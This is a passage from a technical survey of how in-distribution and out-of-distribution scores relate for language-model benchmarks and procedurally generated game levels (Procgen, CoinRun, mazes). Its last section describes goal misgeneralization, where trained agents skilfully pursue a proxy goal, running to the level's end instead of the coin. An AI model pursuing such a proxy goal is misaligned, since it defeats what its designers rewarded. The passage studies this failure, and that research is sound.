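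The choice of which loss to plot on the horizontal axis can move a curve by itself. The 417-million-parameter Llama had a FineWeb-Edu loss of 2.90 when trained on FineWeb-Edu and 3.29 when trained on C4, which puts the C4 model further to the right even if the two are equally good at a benchmark. The team redrew the plots with C4 loss on the horizontal axis and still found that pretraining data had the largest effect, so the choice of axis can't fully explain that effect. But the distance between two of these curves doesn't measure effective robustness.

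As with image models, language models depart from the trend line mainly when their training data changes. In both fields, models with very different designs can follow the same trend if they are trained on the same data.

GPT, OPT and Llama models fell on one accuracy line after fine-tuning on SQuAD, even though their pretraining corpora differ. This seems to conflict with the results in *LLMs on the Line*, but the models in that paper had no task-specific fine-tuning, which may explain the difference. Training every model on the same task could remove much of the advantage some got from their pretraining data, and experiments on benchmark scores support this.

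### Why a predictable loss can give an unpredictable score

The correct answer's loss depends only on the probability of that answer, but accuracy also depends on the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied how this affects five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Scoring a question takes four steps:

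1. Compute the log probability of the correct answer.
2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed answers.
4. Mark the question as right if the correct answer has the largest share.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the log probabilities models gave to correct answers were highly correlated with pretraining compute. The correlation fell as they converted these values to probabilities and compared them with the probabilities of the wrong answers, and it fell further when they computed accuracy.

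A model's loss can improve while its accuracy falls. In an invented example, a small model gives 2% probability to the correct answer and 1% to each of three wrong ones, so it answers correctly with a loss of 3.9. A larger model gives 6% to the correct answer, 8% to one wrong answer and 1% to each of the others. Its loss is lower, at 2.8, but it gets the question wrong. Larger models tend to give more probability to both correct and incorrect choices, though these probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change.

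Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a power law to predict error rates from training loss. The predicted error keeps rising as models get weaker, but a real model's error rate levels off near chance. The fits were fairly good for the average of seven tasks but systematically wrong for some individual tasks, including HellaSwag. Adding a parameter for the chance level improved the fits on HellaSwag and MMLU but may have made them worse on other tasks.

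The loss on a benchmark's correct answers predicted its error rate better than training loss did. When the team plotted error rate against this loss, models from all six pretraining datasets fell roughly on one trend, though the team couldn't find a formula that fitted it well. This suggests that pretraining data affects accuracy mainly by changing the loss on the correct answers. However, all these models shared one training recipe, and current models differ in how much they have been trained to answer questions.

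### Practice at the kind of task in a benchmark

Training a model on questions similar to those in a test can give it an advantage, even if it has never seen the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For instance, developers may add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models harder to compare.

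They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention such practices. To compare models at equal compute, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is chance accuracy and $c_e$ is the value of $\log C$ at which models start to do better than chance. The slope $\alpha$ gives the benefit of further compute. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average lead of the newer models.

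They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. For MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark and format | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
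|---|---|---|
| MMLU, choose from a list | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, choose from a list | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, choose from a list | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, most likely continuation | 0.8 | |
| ARC-Challenge, most likely continuation | 0.1 | |
| HellaSwag, most likely continuation | 1.2 | |

The large gaps all favoured newer models, and none of the gaps below 2 points was statistically significant. The last three rows use a different format, in which the model never sees the list of options and researchers check which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had an advantage only when they had to choose from a list. Memorising the questions should have helped them in both formats, so most of their lead on these three benchmarks probably came from practice with choosing from a list.

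The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because it lacks a similar comparison of formats. Fine-tuning on 600,000 problems can teach a model a lot of arithmetic. The newer models may have learned the same skills during pretraining. If so, their 19-point lead was useful to anyone who wanted to solve such problems without fine-tuning.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also deliberately reproduced the gaps by fine-tuning some of the older models on the task data and comparing them with the same models without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' leads. After both groups received the full fine-tuning, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

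This kind of practice can also make the relation between compute and accuracy look irregular. Among the older models, a linear fit of MMLU accuracy to the logarithm of compute had an $R^2$ of 0.63, which rose to 0.95 after the models were fine-tuned on 64,000 task examples. The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families, which had seemed very different on MMLU and GSM8K, followed similar trends after fine-tuning.

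Newly written questions don't solve the problem, because a model that has practised thousands of school word problems will do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k and stay on the line relating the two scores. It will deviate from the trend only when one of these scores is plotted against its score on a test it has practised less for.

### Fine-tuning every model before testing

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same remedy on a larger scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks on topics such as language inference, common sense, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and scored each one on the same benchmark's test set.

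The table compares rankings with and without this preparation. The first four rows give Kendall's $\tau$, which Liu and colleagues used to measure concurrence.

| | Direct testing | Fine-tuning first |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K and MathQA | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Loss on new text and the 24 benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |
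| Variation in scores that one factor explains | 70% | 86% |

Equal preparation improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It raised the average $\tau$ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite orders fell from about 24% to about 12%. Showing each model five solved examples in the prompt, a weaker form of preparation, raised the average only to 0.61.

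Sampling error explains little of the original disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues counted two models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, the average $\tau$ was 0.58 with direct testing and 0.77 after fine-tuning.

The results for loss on new text are evidence that fine-tuning reveals differences that were already there, rather than creating the agreement artificially. The team ranked the models by their loss on Wikipedia articles, research abstracts and forum questions from 2025, after the models' release. For base models, the ranking before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average was 0.51, probably because that training improves benchmark scores while raising the loss on ordinary text.

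The high averages depend partly on the wide range of model sizes. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the average $\tau$ only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks on average ranked more than a third of model pairs in opposite orders. Agreement between benchmarks was also low for the Yi models, which had similar amounts of pretraining compute, with $\tau$ at 0.25 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after. Among models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the average rose from 0.45 to 0.70. Testing both models on the intended task is still necessary when choosing between two of similar size.

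### What this means for models off the line

When a model is far from the trend on a plot of two benchmarks, unequal practice on the two tasks is now a likely explanation. Fine-tuning all the models on both tasks is a good way to check. If the model then returns to the trend, its unusual position probably came from practice; otherwise, it has another cause. This check is often impossible for commercial models because some providers don't easily allow fine-tuning. Many newer benchmarks also have no training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* addresses the lack of training sets by using reinforcement learning without labelled training data, and reports more stable results than ordinary fine-tuning on one reasoning benchmark.

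Train-before-test doesn't measure robustness to a new source, however, because it trains and tests each model on the same benchmark. Every score is therefore ID, as in Liu and colleagues' study of concurrence. After models had trained on each benchmark's own data, their rankings on MNLI and ANLI agreed closely, with a $\tau$ of 0.88. In BOSS, where models trained only on MNLI, ANLI accuracy followed a V shape and stayed near chance. The model populations also differ, but a model's ability to learn ANLI clearly differs from its ability to handle ANLI without training on it.

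The choice of benchmarks may also make the agreement look more general than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. They also left out a version of PAWS, the test with rearranged words, because its direct ranking was negatively correlated with those of 23 other benchmarks. They plausibly attribute this to an unusual prompt format, but PAWS was also one of the tests on which fine-tuned models stayed near chance in earlier studies.

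## Scores on training levels and held-out levels of generated games

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes a series of actions, each of which affects what it observes next, whereas a language model on a benchmark gives one answer at a time. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses each action based on the agent's observations. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it.

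Many of the published pairs of scores for agents come from video games with computer-generated levels. Researchers train an agent on some levels, then measure its return on those levels and on others it has never played. These two scores measure something different from ID and OOD performance, and they are much less closely related than the ID and OOD scores of image models.

### Sixteen games and a fixed set of training levels

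An agent tested on the same few levels it trained on can do well by memorising them. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games designed to make memorising harder. A program generates each level from a number, which determines the layout, the background and the positions of enemies and other objects. In CoinRun, introduced in a 2019 paper, the agent runs and jumps past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, and in StarPilot, a spaceship dodges and shoots enemies. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and chooses from 15 actions.

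In the standard test, an agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays levels drawn from all those the generator can produce, nearly all of which are new to it. On the hard setting, the agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. The easy setting uses 200 levels and 25 million steps, and needs about an eighth of the compute. The usual baseline algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely but limits how far each update can change the policy.

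Points are worth different amounts in different games, so Cobbe and colleagues average normalized returns:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$R_{\min}$ is the return of an agent trained with its view of the game blanked out, and $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best return possible. On easy CoinRun they are 5 and 10, so a return of 8.6 becomes a normalized return of 0.72. Raw returns on this game make agents look better than they are, because an agent that can't see the game can still get half the maximum.

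Normalized return is negative when an agent does worse than the blind agent, so it can't always be plotted on a probit or logit axis. In some games, such as Ninja, the raw return can be converted to a score that avoids this problem. An agent gets 10 points in Ninja for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so dividing the return by 10 gives the share of levels the agent completes, which could be plotted on a probit axis like any accuracy.

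### Procgen's axes and the image axes

The image plots compare two scores on pictures that the models never trained on, one from the training distribution and one from elsewhere. A Procgen plot instead has the score on training levels on the horizontal axis and the score on held-out levels on the vertical axis. The same generator produces both sets of levels, so the held-out score is an ID score, which an image plot would show on the horizontal axis. The standard Procgen test has no OOD score.

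If $R(\pi, l)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $l$, the difference between the two Procgen scores is

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\pi, l_i) - \mathbb{E}_{l \sim q}\big[R(\pi, l)\big]$$

where $l_1, \dots, l_n$ are the training levels and $q$ is the generator's distribution. If someone drew 200 levels after fixing a policy, this gap would be zero on average. It becomes positive because training adjusts the policy to those particular levels.

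Reinforcement learning researchers call the difference between scores on training levels and held-out levels the generalization gap. Recht and colleagues used the same term for only the random error from sampling a new test set. Most of their ImageNet drop came from the distribution gap, which is zero by design in Procgen. The difference in Procgen scores comes mostly from the agent having trained on the training levels.

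For image classifiers, the closest equivalent to this comparison would be to plot accuracy on training images against accuracy on held-out images. The plot would show little for many networks, because they classify almost all of their training images correctly. To make a plot for agents that is comparable to the image plots, researchers would need to test every agent on held-out levels from the generator that made its training levels and on levels from an altered generator, for instance one that adds unfamiliar backgrounds or obstacles.

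### How many levels close the gap

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, with four runs per set. Agents trained on small sets scored much higher on their training levels than on held-out levels in almost every game. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

In many games, agents also did better on their training levels once the number of those levels passed a certain point. This is surprising, because larger training sets are usually harder for supervised models to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to an implicit curriculum, meaning that some levels teach skills that help with others. A larger set probably includes more levels that an agent can learn from early on.

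Agents trained on more levels approach the diagonal, where the two scores are equal, so agents trained on 200 levels and on 10,000 levels probably wouldn't share one line. In contrast, image models trained on a small part of CIFAR-10 stayed on the same line as the other image models.

An experiment with a fixed order of levels shows how misleading a training score can be. Agents always started on the same first level, moved on to the next when they succeeded, and started over when they failed. They rarely got past the 20th level. In most games, they became competent at the first several levels, but their scores on randomly ordered levels showed they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

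The variety of examples also matters when an agent learns by imitation. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) gave agents recorded play to copy before or during their own practice. In Ninja and Climber, recordings from a wider range of levels helped more than recordings of better play.

### Gaps game by game

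The gap varies a lot between games. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, list PPO's average returns over ten runs on the easy setting with 200 training levels. The next table converts them to normalized returns, with each gap calculated before rounding:

| Game | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunder | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
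| BossFight | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Chaser | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| StarPilot | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| FruitBot | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Leaper | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Climber | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| BigFish | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| CoinRun | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| CaveFlyer | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Dodgeball | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Ninja | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Miner | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Jumper | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
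| Heist | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.71 |
| Maze | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The two largest gaps are in games with mazes, where a route learned on one level doesn't work on another. PPO solved about 91% of its training mazes and 55% of the new ones, while the blind agent's score corresponds to solving 50%. On Heist, where the agent must also collect keys and open locks, PPO did worse than the blind agent on held-out levels, and none of the seven algorithms that Raileanu and Fergus list beat the blind agent there.

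A small gap between training and held-out scores can mean that an agent generalises well or that it has hardly learned the game. PPO scored high on both sets of levels in FruitBot and close to zero on both in Plunder. Raileanu and Fergus's own method, IDAAC, had a gap of 0.05 on Plunder, about the same as PPO's, but scored 0.79 on training levels and 0.74 on held-out ones.

### Methods that change the gap

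Raileanu and Fergus trace part of the gap to the value function, the part of the network that predicts future reward. In their example, two Ninja levels start almost identically, except for the background. A PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.999 in their experiments, so the correct predictions at the start are about 9.8 and 9.5. The best first action is the same in both levels, but the value function has to predict a different value for each, and it can do so by memorising which background goes with which length.

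PPO usually shares most of its network between the policy and the value function, so these memorised details can also affect which actions the agent picks. Among PPO agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels, those trained on more levels scored higher on held-out levels but had larger errors in their value predictions. This fits the paper's explanation, though returns may simply be harder to predict when there are more levels.

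IDAAC addresses this in three steps:

1. A separate network learns the value function, so its errors no longer change the policy network directly.
2. The policy network learns to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. This depends less on how long the level is.
3. A third network tries to tell which of two moments in an episode came first, and the policy network learns features that make this difficult.

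DAAC is the same method without the third step. Both did much better than PPO on held-out levels, and DAAC alone achieved most of the improvement.

In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) instead changed how training levels are chosen. Their method, PLR, replays levels more often if the agent's value predictions there were recently far off, on the theory that the agent still has something to learn from them. It also revisits levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their error estimates are out of date. Jiang (2023) reports in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that PLR significantly narrowed the gap in 7 of the 16 easy games. UCB-DrAC, which trains agents to ignore cropping, colour changes and other changes to the image, did so in 5, and the two methods together did so in 10.

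In *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Chamberlain and colleagues (2022) gave the network's last internal layer a hyperbolic geometry. The volume of hyperbolic space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree. They expected this to suit the branching futures of a game and leave less room for irrelevant details such as backgrounds. Their best version of PPO scored 36% higher than ordinary PPO on held-out levels and 13% higher on training levels.

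In the same study, training PPO with a simple form of data augmentation, random cropping of the images, lowered its average training score from 0.56 to 0.45 but left its held-out score almost unchanged, at 0.35. Anyone comparing the two agents by training score would have expected cropping to lower the held-out score substantially.

### Whether algorithms fall on a line

There seems to be no published study that fits a trend to the training and held-out scores of many Procgen agents. The tables in Raileanu and Fergus's paper allow a rough attempt with six algorithms. All six had the same 200 training levels, 25 million steps and ten runs per game. Besides the four algorithms already described, they are Mixreg, which trains on blends of pictures from different moments, and phasic policy gradient (PPG), whose developers designed it to learn quickly. The averages below cover all 16 games, and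 neither they nor the fits that follow come from the paper:

| Algorithm | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Mixreg | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| UCB-DrAC | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| PPG | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| DAAC | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| IDAAC | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

A straight line through these six points has an $R^2$ of 0.48, compared with more than 0.99 for the closest image trends. PPG is far ahead on training levels but behind DAAC and IDAAC on held-out ones. With only six points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with a close linear trend or no trend.

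Some of the entries are also doubtful. The table omits PLR because its listed training scores can't be right. They include 2.6 on StarPilot, where PLR scored 27.9 on held-out levels, and they contradict the paper's average, which puts PLR slightly above PPO on training levels. Mixreg did better on held-out levels than on its training levels in five games, which is odd because the same generator made both sets. Removing Mixreg lowers $R^2$ to 0.44.

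PPG's result on Climber needs checking too. PPG and IDAAC both scored 10.2 on their training levels, but PPG scored only 2.8 on held-out ones and IDAAC scored 8.3. If correct, this would be the clearest case of equal training scores with very different held-out scores. But the table gives the same figures for PPG on Heist, a mean of 2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so one entry may be a copying error. Leaving out Climber raises $R^2$ to 0.57.

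Averages over 16 games can hide how the algorithms rank within each game. Six algorithms make 15 pairs per game, or 240 in all. Training and held-out scores rank 158 of these pairs in the same order and 64 in opposite orders, with ties in the other 18. The average Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.39.

The agreement depends strongly on the game. It was perfect on Plunder, high on BigFish ($\tau$ = 0.87), about zero on Miner and Jumper, and negative on Maze (−0.40). Across the eight games where PPO had the smallest gaps, $\tau$ averaged 0.66, and across the other eight it averaged 0.13. This is partly expected because two nearly equal scores usually rank algorithms the same way. In games where memorising levels raises the training score, that score mostly measures how well the agent memorised them. PPO solved 91% of its training mazes and IDAAC only 64%, but both solved about 55% of the new ones.

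Cetin and colleagues' results look more like a line. They tested four versions of PPO and four of Rainbow, an algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience. $R^2$ is 0.93 for the eight agents' reported average scores. This high value comes mostly from the large difference between the two algorithms, since every version of Rainbow did worse than every version of PPO on both sets of levels. $R^2$ is 0.59 among the PPO versions and 0.68 among the Rainbow versions, with only four points in each fit. The averages also appear to count any score below the blind agent's as zero, which hides how badly Rainbow did in some games.

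### Seeds, episodes and implementations

Part of the scatter is noise, because training the same algorithm with a different random seed can give a quite different agent. PPO's held-out return on Leaper had a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 2.2 over Raileanu and Fergus's ten runs, so even the mean is uncertain by well over a point either way.

The precision of a score also depends on the number of test episodes. If an agent completes 65% of Ninja levels, for a return of 6.5, the 95% confidence interval with 100 test episodes is about 0.9 points either way. The seven algorithms in Raileanu and Fergus's table all scored between 5.9 and 7.2 on held-out Ninja levels, so a single run tested on 100 levels could hardly separate them. Jiang and colleagues used 100 held-out levels per game and Cetin and colleagues used 100 episodes, but they reduced this error by averaging over ten and five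 runs, respectively.

Sampling error may also explain why some agents scored higher on unseen levels than on their training levels. One of Cetin and colleagues' hyperbolic agents scored 37.1 on its StarPilot training levels and 41.2 on the full distribution. The paper reports more than a hundred pairs of scores, so a few reversals of this size could occur by chance.

Combining results from different papers would give a bigger model population but a less reliable plot. Both papers trained PPO for 25 million steps on 200 easy levels, yet their scores differ widely:

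| PPO returns | Training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish, Raileanu and Fergus | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| BigFish, Cetin and colleagues | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Chaser, Raileanu and Fergus | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Chaser, Cetin and colleagues | 6.6 | 5.9 |

On both games, the two implementations' scores on training levels differ by more than the gap most researchers would want to study on Chaser. A trend fitted across papers would reflect differences in code and settings as well as differences between algorithms.

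Scores also depend on the network. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO with four networks of different sizes on 500 hard levels. Larger networks did much better on held-out levels, and the smallest, a design that was common for Atari games, learned almost nothing. A fair test of the trend would vary the network, the training length and the algorithm in one code base, as the image surveys did.

### The 2020 competition

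*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a NeurIPS 2020 competition that came closer to this by running everyone's code under the same rules. The ten finalists' algorithms trained separately on each of 20 games, 16 of them public and four that the entrants had never seen. Each agent had 8 million steps and two hours on one graphics processor.

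One track let the agents train on unlimited levels, and the other allowed only 200. In both, the organisers tested the trained agents on 1,000 random levels per game and kept the best of three trials. Some of the results were:

| Team | Main algorithm | Unlimited levels | 200 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | PPG | 0.768 (1st) | 0.608 (1st) |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.670 (7th) | 0.529 (2nd) |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.734 (2nd) | 0.445 (8th) |
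| three_thirds | Reactor and soft actor-critic | 0.692 (6th) | 0.369 (10th) |
| Organisers' baseline | PPO | 0.370 (11th) | 0.200 (11th) |

Each track used separately trained agents, and teams could enter different code in each, so these are not training and held-out scores of the same agent. The comparison shows whether a method that learns quickly from endless new levels also does well when trained on only 200.

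A line fitted to the two scores across all eleven entries has an $R^2$ of 0.71, but this fit depends heavily on the baseline, which is far below the rest on both tracks. Among the ten finalists alone, $R^2$ falls to 0.26 and the rank correlation is only 0.30.

Two entries that use the same algorithm can land far apart on such a plot, as the two PPO entries do. MSRL kept the basic algorithm but enlarged the network, tuned its settings carefully and added a penalty on large weights. Its score with 200 levels was more than twice the baseline's. MSRL found that data augmentation didn't help, but several other teams used it successfully.

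### A result from 2026

Researchers still use Procgen but don't always report scores on both training and held-out levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new method on the easy setting with 200 training levels. The method's average normalized return on held-out levels was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for PPO. The largest gains were on games such as BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, while Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult.

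The main results omit scores on the training levels, so readers can't tell whether the method narrowed the gap or just learned the games better. The held-out score of 0.40 is lower than the 0.50 that IDAAC reached in 2021, although the two papers' implementations may not be comparable.

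## Experiments in which training score and outside score come apart

In the Procgen results, agents usually differ in both training score and outside score, so it is hard to tell why the two scores diverge. Some experiments avoid this by training every agent to about the same score and then testing it under changed conditions. Even then, agents can perform very differently on new levels, and an agent can keep its skills in a changed game but go to the wrong place. Similar experiments on language models are more disputed, because a small change to the training data can reverse the result.

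### Memorised mazes

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect valuable objects and avoid harmful ones in small grid mazes. The best possible score in every maze was 2.1. They varied the number of training mazes and tested the agents on new mazes from the same generator. The table gives the average of the top three agents on the simplest kind of maze, for a fully connected network and for a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every part of the picture:

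| Training mazes | Training score, both networks | New mazes, fully connected | New mazes, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

To see how much the agents could memorise, the team flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes with probability one half. Agents then couldn't predict an object's value from its appearance, so they could only learn the values maze by maze. With 1,000 such mazes, agents still scored 2.0 in training but below zero on ordinary new mazes.

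Researchers had often tried to detect memorisation by adding randomness to the training game, for instance by moving the agent's starting point or sometimes repeating its previous action. Agents that had memorised their mazes still scored high under both changes, and researchers could detect the memorisation only by testing the agents on separate levels.

On a plot of training score against score on new mazes, these agents fall on a vertical line, so they follow no trend. But as in the standard Procgen test, neither score is an OOD score.

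The number of training levels needed to close the gap varies between games. Zhang and colleagues' convolutional agents closed it with 10,000 mazes, but *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a sizeable gap with 20,000 mazes in a game where the agent sees only the area around it. The gap can be extreme with a single training level. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a Zelda game scored near the maximum on that level but often below a random policy on others.

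### Scoreboards and backgrounds

An agent can also rely on parts of the picture that are unrelated to the rules of the game. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earns reward by moving right. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent's actions highlighted the timer, the clouds and the background textures, all of which change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training reward of 5,000.

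When the team covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

A linear example shows why the training score can't detect this kind of overfitting. Suppose that each observation contains two encodings of the true state $s$. The encoding $W_c s$ is the same in every level, while $W_\theta s$ depends on the level $\theta$. Multiplying by the transposed matrix decodes either one. If $P$ is the best policy for the true state, then an agent trained on one level can use any mixture of the two:

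$$\text{action} = \alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s) = P s$$

Every value of $\alpha$ gives the same actions on the training levels, and so the same training score. On a new level, $W_\theta^\top$ no longer decodes the level-specific part, so only the policy with $\alpha = 1$ still works. Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent can't completely remove the level-specific part in a one-step version of this problem.

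They also trained 16 image networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen reached the maximum training score of 10.0, but their scores on new levels ranged from 3.0 to 6.5, so they form another vertical line when new-level score is plotted against training score.

Larger networks memorised fewer levels in a test where the observations contained only level-specific information. A small standard network could memorise 30 levels, a somewhat larger one called IMPALA could memorise 2, and a still larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even 2. On new levels of CoinRun, the largest of these three networks did best and the smallest did worst.

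### The displaced coin

In ordinary CoinRun levels, including new ones, the coin is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on such levels, then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This test is out-of-distribution because the team changed the level generator.

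In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent acts capably in a changed environment but gets a low reward because it pursues something other than what it was rewarded for in training. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

The training score would hardly distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that doesn't. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on ordinary levels got a randomly placed coin 59% of the time without seeking it out. If 2% of the training levels had displaced coins, an agent like this would miss the coin in only about 0.8% of all training levels. Ordinary CoinRun levels don't penalise it at all, so the task is underspecified, as MNLI is for models that rely on shared words.

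How much the goal's location must vary in training to prevent the failure depends on the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's possible locations covered quite a large region.

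Changing the coin's position in training raises the out-of-distribution score but has little effect on the in-distribution score. This resembles the way some image models move to a different line when their training data changes, but the study included too few kinds of agent to fit a line for those trained with the change or those trained without it.

Langosco and colleagues chose a shift that would separate the coin from the right-hand end of the level, which always went together in training. Their result shows that training score and outside score can diverge severely, but not how often this happens under shifts that weren't designed to cause it. However, the link between the coin and the right-hand end was already part of a standard benchmark.

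### Wrong aim or lost skill

Return alone doesn't show whether an agent has the wrong aim or has lost its skill. Suppose two agents each get the coin in 59% of test levels, for a return of 5.9 out of 10. One finishes nearly every level but collects the coin only when it is in the way. The other always heads for the coin, but in 41% of levels it dies before reaching it. More practice at avoiding enemies would help only the second agent.

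Langosco and colleagues counted dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability, and reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralization. They also measured how often an agent hit an invisible coin by accident. Without this baseline, an agent that gets the coin in more than half of the levels could appear to be looking for it. In the 2023 replication, the baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels, only 3.6 percentage points less than the trained agent.

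Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through the environment. One treats the agent as pursuing some goal $R$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta(R)$$

Here $\eta(R)$ is the probability of each possible goal before anyone has observed the agent. The other explanation, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is a similar sum over policies that need not pursue a goal. Goal misgeneralization requires a low reward and $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$.

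In a small grid world, one policy went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. Its $-\log p$ was 14.1 under the goal-directed explanation and 30 under the other, so the goal-directed explanation was far more likely. Another policy got stuck when its starting point moved, and its values were 72 and 69, respectively. Both policies failed the task, but the calculation supports the goal-directed explanation only for the first. The method needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

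Even when an agent clearly has the wrong aim, it may take another experiment to find out what the aim is. The CoinRun agents could have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. When the team made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. But its value function predicted the most reward just before the wall, so its policy and value function had learned different substitutes for the coin.

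### A card game and a street map

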